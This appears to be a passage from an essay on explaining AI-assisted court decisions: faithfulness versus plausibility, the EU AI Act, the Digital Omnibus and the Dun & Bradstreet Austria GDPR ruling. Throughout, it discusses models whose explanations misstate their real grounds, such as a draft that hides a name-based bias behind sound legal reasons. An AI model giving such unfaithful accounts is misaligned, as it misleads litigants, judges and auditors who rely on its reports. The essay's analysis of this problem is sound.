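Suppose an opaque model gets 2% of deposit disputes wrong, each error costs €1,000, and its unfaithful explanations help nobody to find the errors. The average cost is €20 per case. If an interpretable model is equally accurate and lets the parties catch a quarter of the errors, the cost falls to €15, so the explanations are worth up to €5 each. But if the interpretable model gets 3% of cases wrong, the cost is €22.50 even with a quarter of the errors caught, and a utilitarian would choose the opaque model.

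This sum understates the benefit because it treats every error separately. One tenant who discovers that the model ignores arrears may get the error corrected for everyone, and Metikoš and Van Domselaar stress that a court system's mistakes can affect many litigants at once.

They favour the relational approach, but they also want explanations to be specific to the case and faithful, even if this sometimes reduces accuracy. Otherwise, a litigant might receive a friendly, comprehensible explanation, feel respected, and still have no way to find the error that decided her case. This seems right where a court uses the model to decide or draft, because a right to contest a decision is of little use if the reasons that the party attacks played no part in it.

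Cynthia Rudin had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 on more technical grounds. As Metikoš and Van Domselaar recount, she calls explanations of an opaque model "approximations" because they come from a second method that only imitates the model. Several contradictory approximations can fit the same model. If an approximation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets reasons for an outcome the model didn't reach. Rudin therefore argues that courts should predict reoffending with models that people can inspect directly. She argues that these can be just as accurate, though they may cost more to develop.

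Her argument is strongest for tasks like predicting reoffending, where a short list of facts may be enough. It is harder to apply to a tenancy file full of letters. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that a strict requirement might exclude large language models from court altogether. The insurance experiment described earlier also suggests that making a model interpretable can make it less accurate on text.

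### What a party, a judge and an auditor need

Billi (2025), in *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, suggests that citizens may want only the outcome of a case, while judges need the full legal reasoning. The outcome may be enough for a tenant who has won, but a tenant who has lost and is considering an appeal, which is the situation at the centre of Billi's thesis, needs much more.

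A losing party, such as a tenant, needs the legal justification because an appeal must identify a wrong rule, a wrong finding or a wrong application. She also needs a faithful account of how the model used the facts of her case. If the model treated her payment marked "loan" as a loan, and therefore counted her as in arrears, she has to know this to bring the right evidence. Unlike a full description of the model, a statement such as "if this payment had counted as rent, the result would have been different" would help her, provided that someone has actually run the model with that change.

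Even then, she may lack the time, money or expertise to use the information. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that some scholars speak of a "transparency fallacy", because few litigants or lawyers can audit an AI system. This is a good reason not to leave the search for bias to the parties.

A judge checking a draft most needs the justification, with a source for each rule and a document for each finding. She can compare these with the statute and the file whether or not they caused the model's verdict. If she checks everything, faithfulness adds little. But courts introduce such tools to save time, so she is likely to check only part of the draft. She then needs to know which facts the model relied on, or she may check a paragraph that had no effect on the verdict and miss the one that did.

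Some AI systems for courts already give written reasons. INACIA, a Brazilian system that Metikoš and Van Domselaar describe, uses a language model to sort cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive", and then explain the choice. If the model writes the category first, a judge should treat the reasons as an argument for it, not as a record of how the model chose it. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, gives only a general description of how it works and can't explain individual predictions.

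An auditor looking for bias needs a faithful explanation, and a legal justification is of little use to her. In the cleaning charges example, 200 good arguments can conceal a preference for local names. She needs permission to run many altered cases through the model, and preferably access to its internal workings. A persuasive explanation may even mislead her by convincing her that the names don't need testing.

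### What European law asks for

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants the right to a reasoned judgment and to adversarial proceedings, which include access to the documents the court holds. Metikoš and Van Domselaar wrote in December 2025 that no case law had yet clarified what these rights mean for AI in courts. Two European Union laws deal with explanations more directly.

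#### The AI Act

The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act include those that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. This entry probably does not cover a landlords' association that uses a model to check its own deadlines.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them, here the court, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the affected person, here the tenant, ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

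Neither article sets a standard of faithfulness in the technical sense. An explanation that misreports how the model decided would hardly help a court interpret the model's output, but Article 13 doesn't prescribe a test to detect such an explanation. Under Article 86, a court might say that it used a system to summarise the file and based its decision on the missed deadline. Both statements could be true and still not reveal that the summary left out a payment because of the tenant's name. Billi also observes that the Act doesn't require fully transparent models.

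On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that changed the dates. It entered into force in July. The requirements for Annex III systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, as Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

It is less clear whether the Omnibus postponed Article 86. The Commission's proposal, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and the Omnibus delays only particular duties and types of system. Article 86 therefore seems not to have been postponed, though anyone relying on it should check the final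 text in the Official Journal. It is also doubtful that Article 86 will have much practical effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are in one of the postponed sections.

The proposal also delayed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. If the final text kept that delay, a tenant might for a time have a right to an explanation without having a right to be told that such a system was involved.

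#### The GDPR and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

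Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court found clear signs that the firm's information was contrary to the facts. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. This was strong evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

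An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed the minimum disclosure that would let CK check the firm's account. The firm would have to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which CK could have used to test whether the formula produced the scores the firm had actually issued.

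The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. If the explanation involves trade secrets, the firm must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

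Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act settles how faithful an explanation must be. This is correct if they mean a measure or threshold, since the Court names no test or acceptable margin of error. But the judgment's phrase "actually applied" is hard to reconcile with an explanation that is merely plausible. If a firm told a tenant that her arrears had lowered her score when the real cause was her postcode, it would not have described the principles it applied, even if arrears were a reasonable ground. The judgment thus requires something close to faithfulness, at a level of detail an ordinary person can follow.

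The suggestion about changed data amounts to a counterfactual test, so it is also practical for language models. The result can still mislead if the firm chooses selectively what to test, for instance by reporting the effect of the rent and never testing the name.

This right has limited reach in court because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that it would apply to "robot judges" but not to tools that assist human ones. The distinction may be less clear than that, because in CK's case the phone company refused the contract, yet the duty to explain fell on the firm that had produced the score. If a judge routinely signed a model's drafts without reading them, one could at least ask whether the judge or the model had made the decision.

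### How explanations affect the people who use them

Much of the debate assumes that people will use a faithful explanation well, which would have to be tested separately. Metikoš and Van Domselaar cite a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues in which people saw algorithmic decisions as fairer when they could get an explanation and contest the result. Older research on courts and police found that people value fair treatment whether or not they win. These findings concern how procedures feel to people, and an unfaithful explanation could produce the same feeling. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that authorities might exploit this.

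A better measure of over-reliance is how often people accept wrong answers. In the experiment on fraudulent emails described earlier, people who saw the model's concepts accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only its answer, but they still accepted almost a third of its mistakes. The participants weren't judging legal documents. A lawyer with a file to consult might catch more mistakes, or might trust a well-written draft more than a list of concepts.

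Billi acknowledges that he had no access to a diverse group of lawyers and citizens who could test the explanations in his thesis. With such a group, a researcher could compare faithful explanations with merely plausible ones. Court clerks would receive draft decisions with wrong verdicts. Half of the clerks would see the model's real ground for the verdict, such as its failure to count a payment marked "loan", and the other half would see a plausible legal argument that had played no part in the verdict. The researcher would then count how many wrong drafts each group approved.
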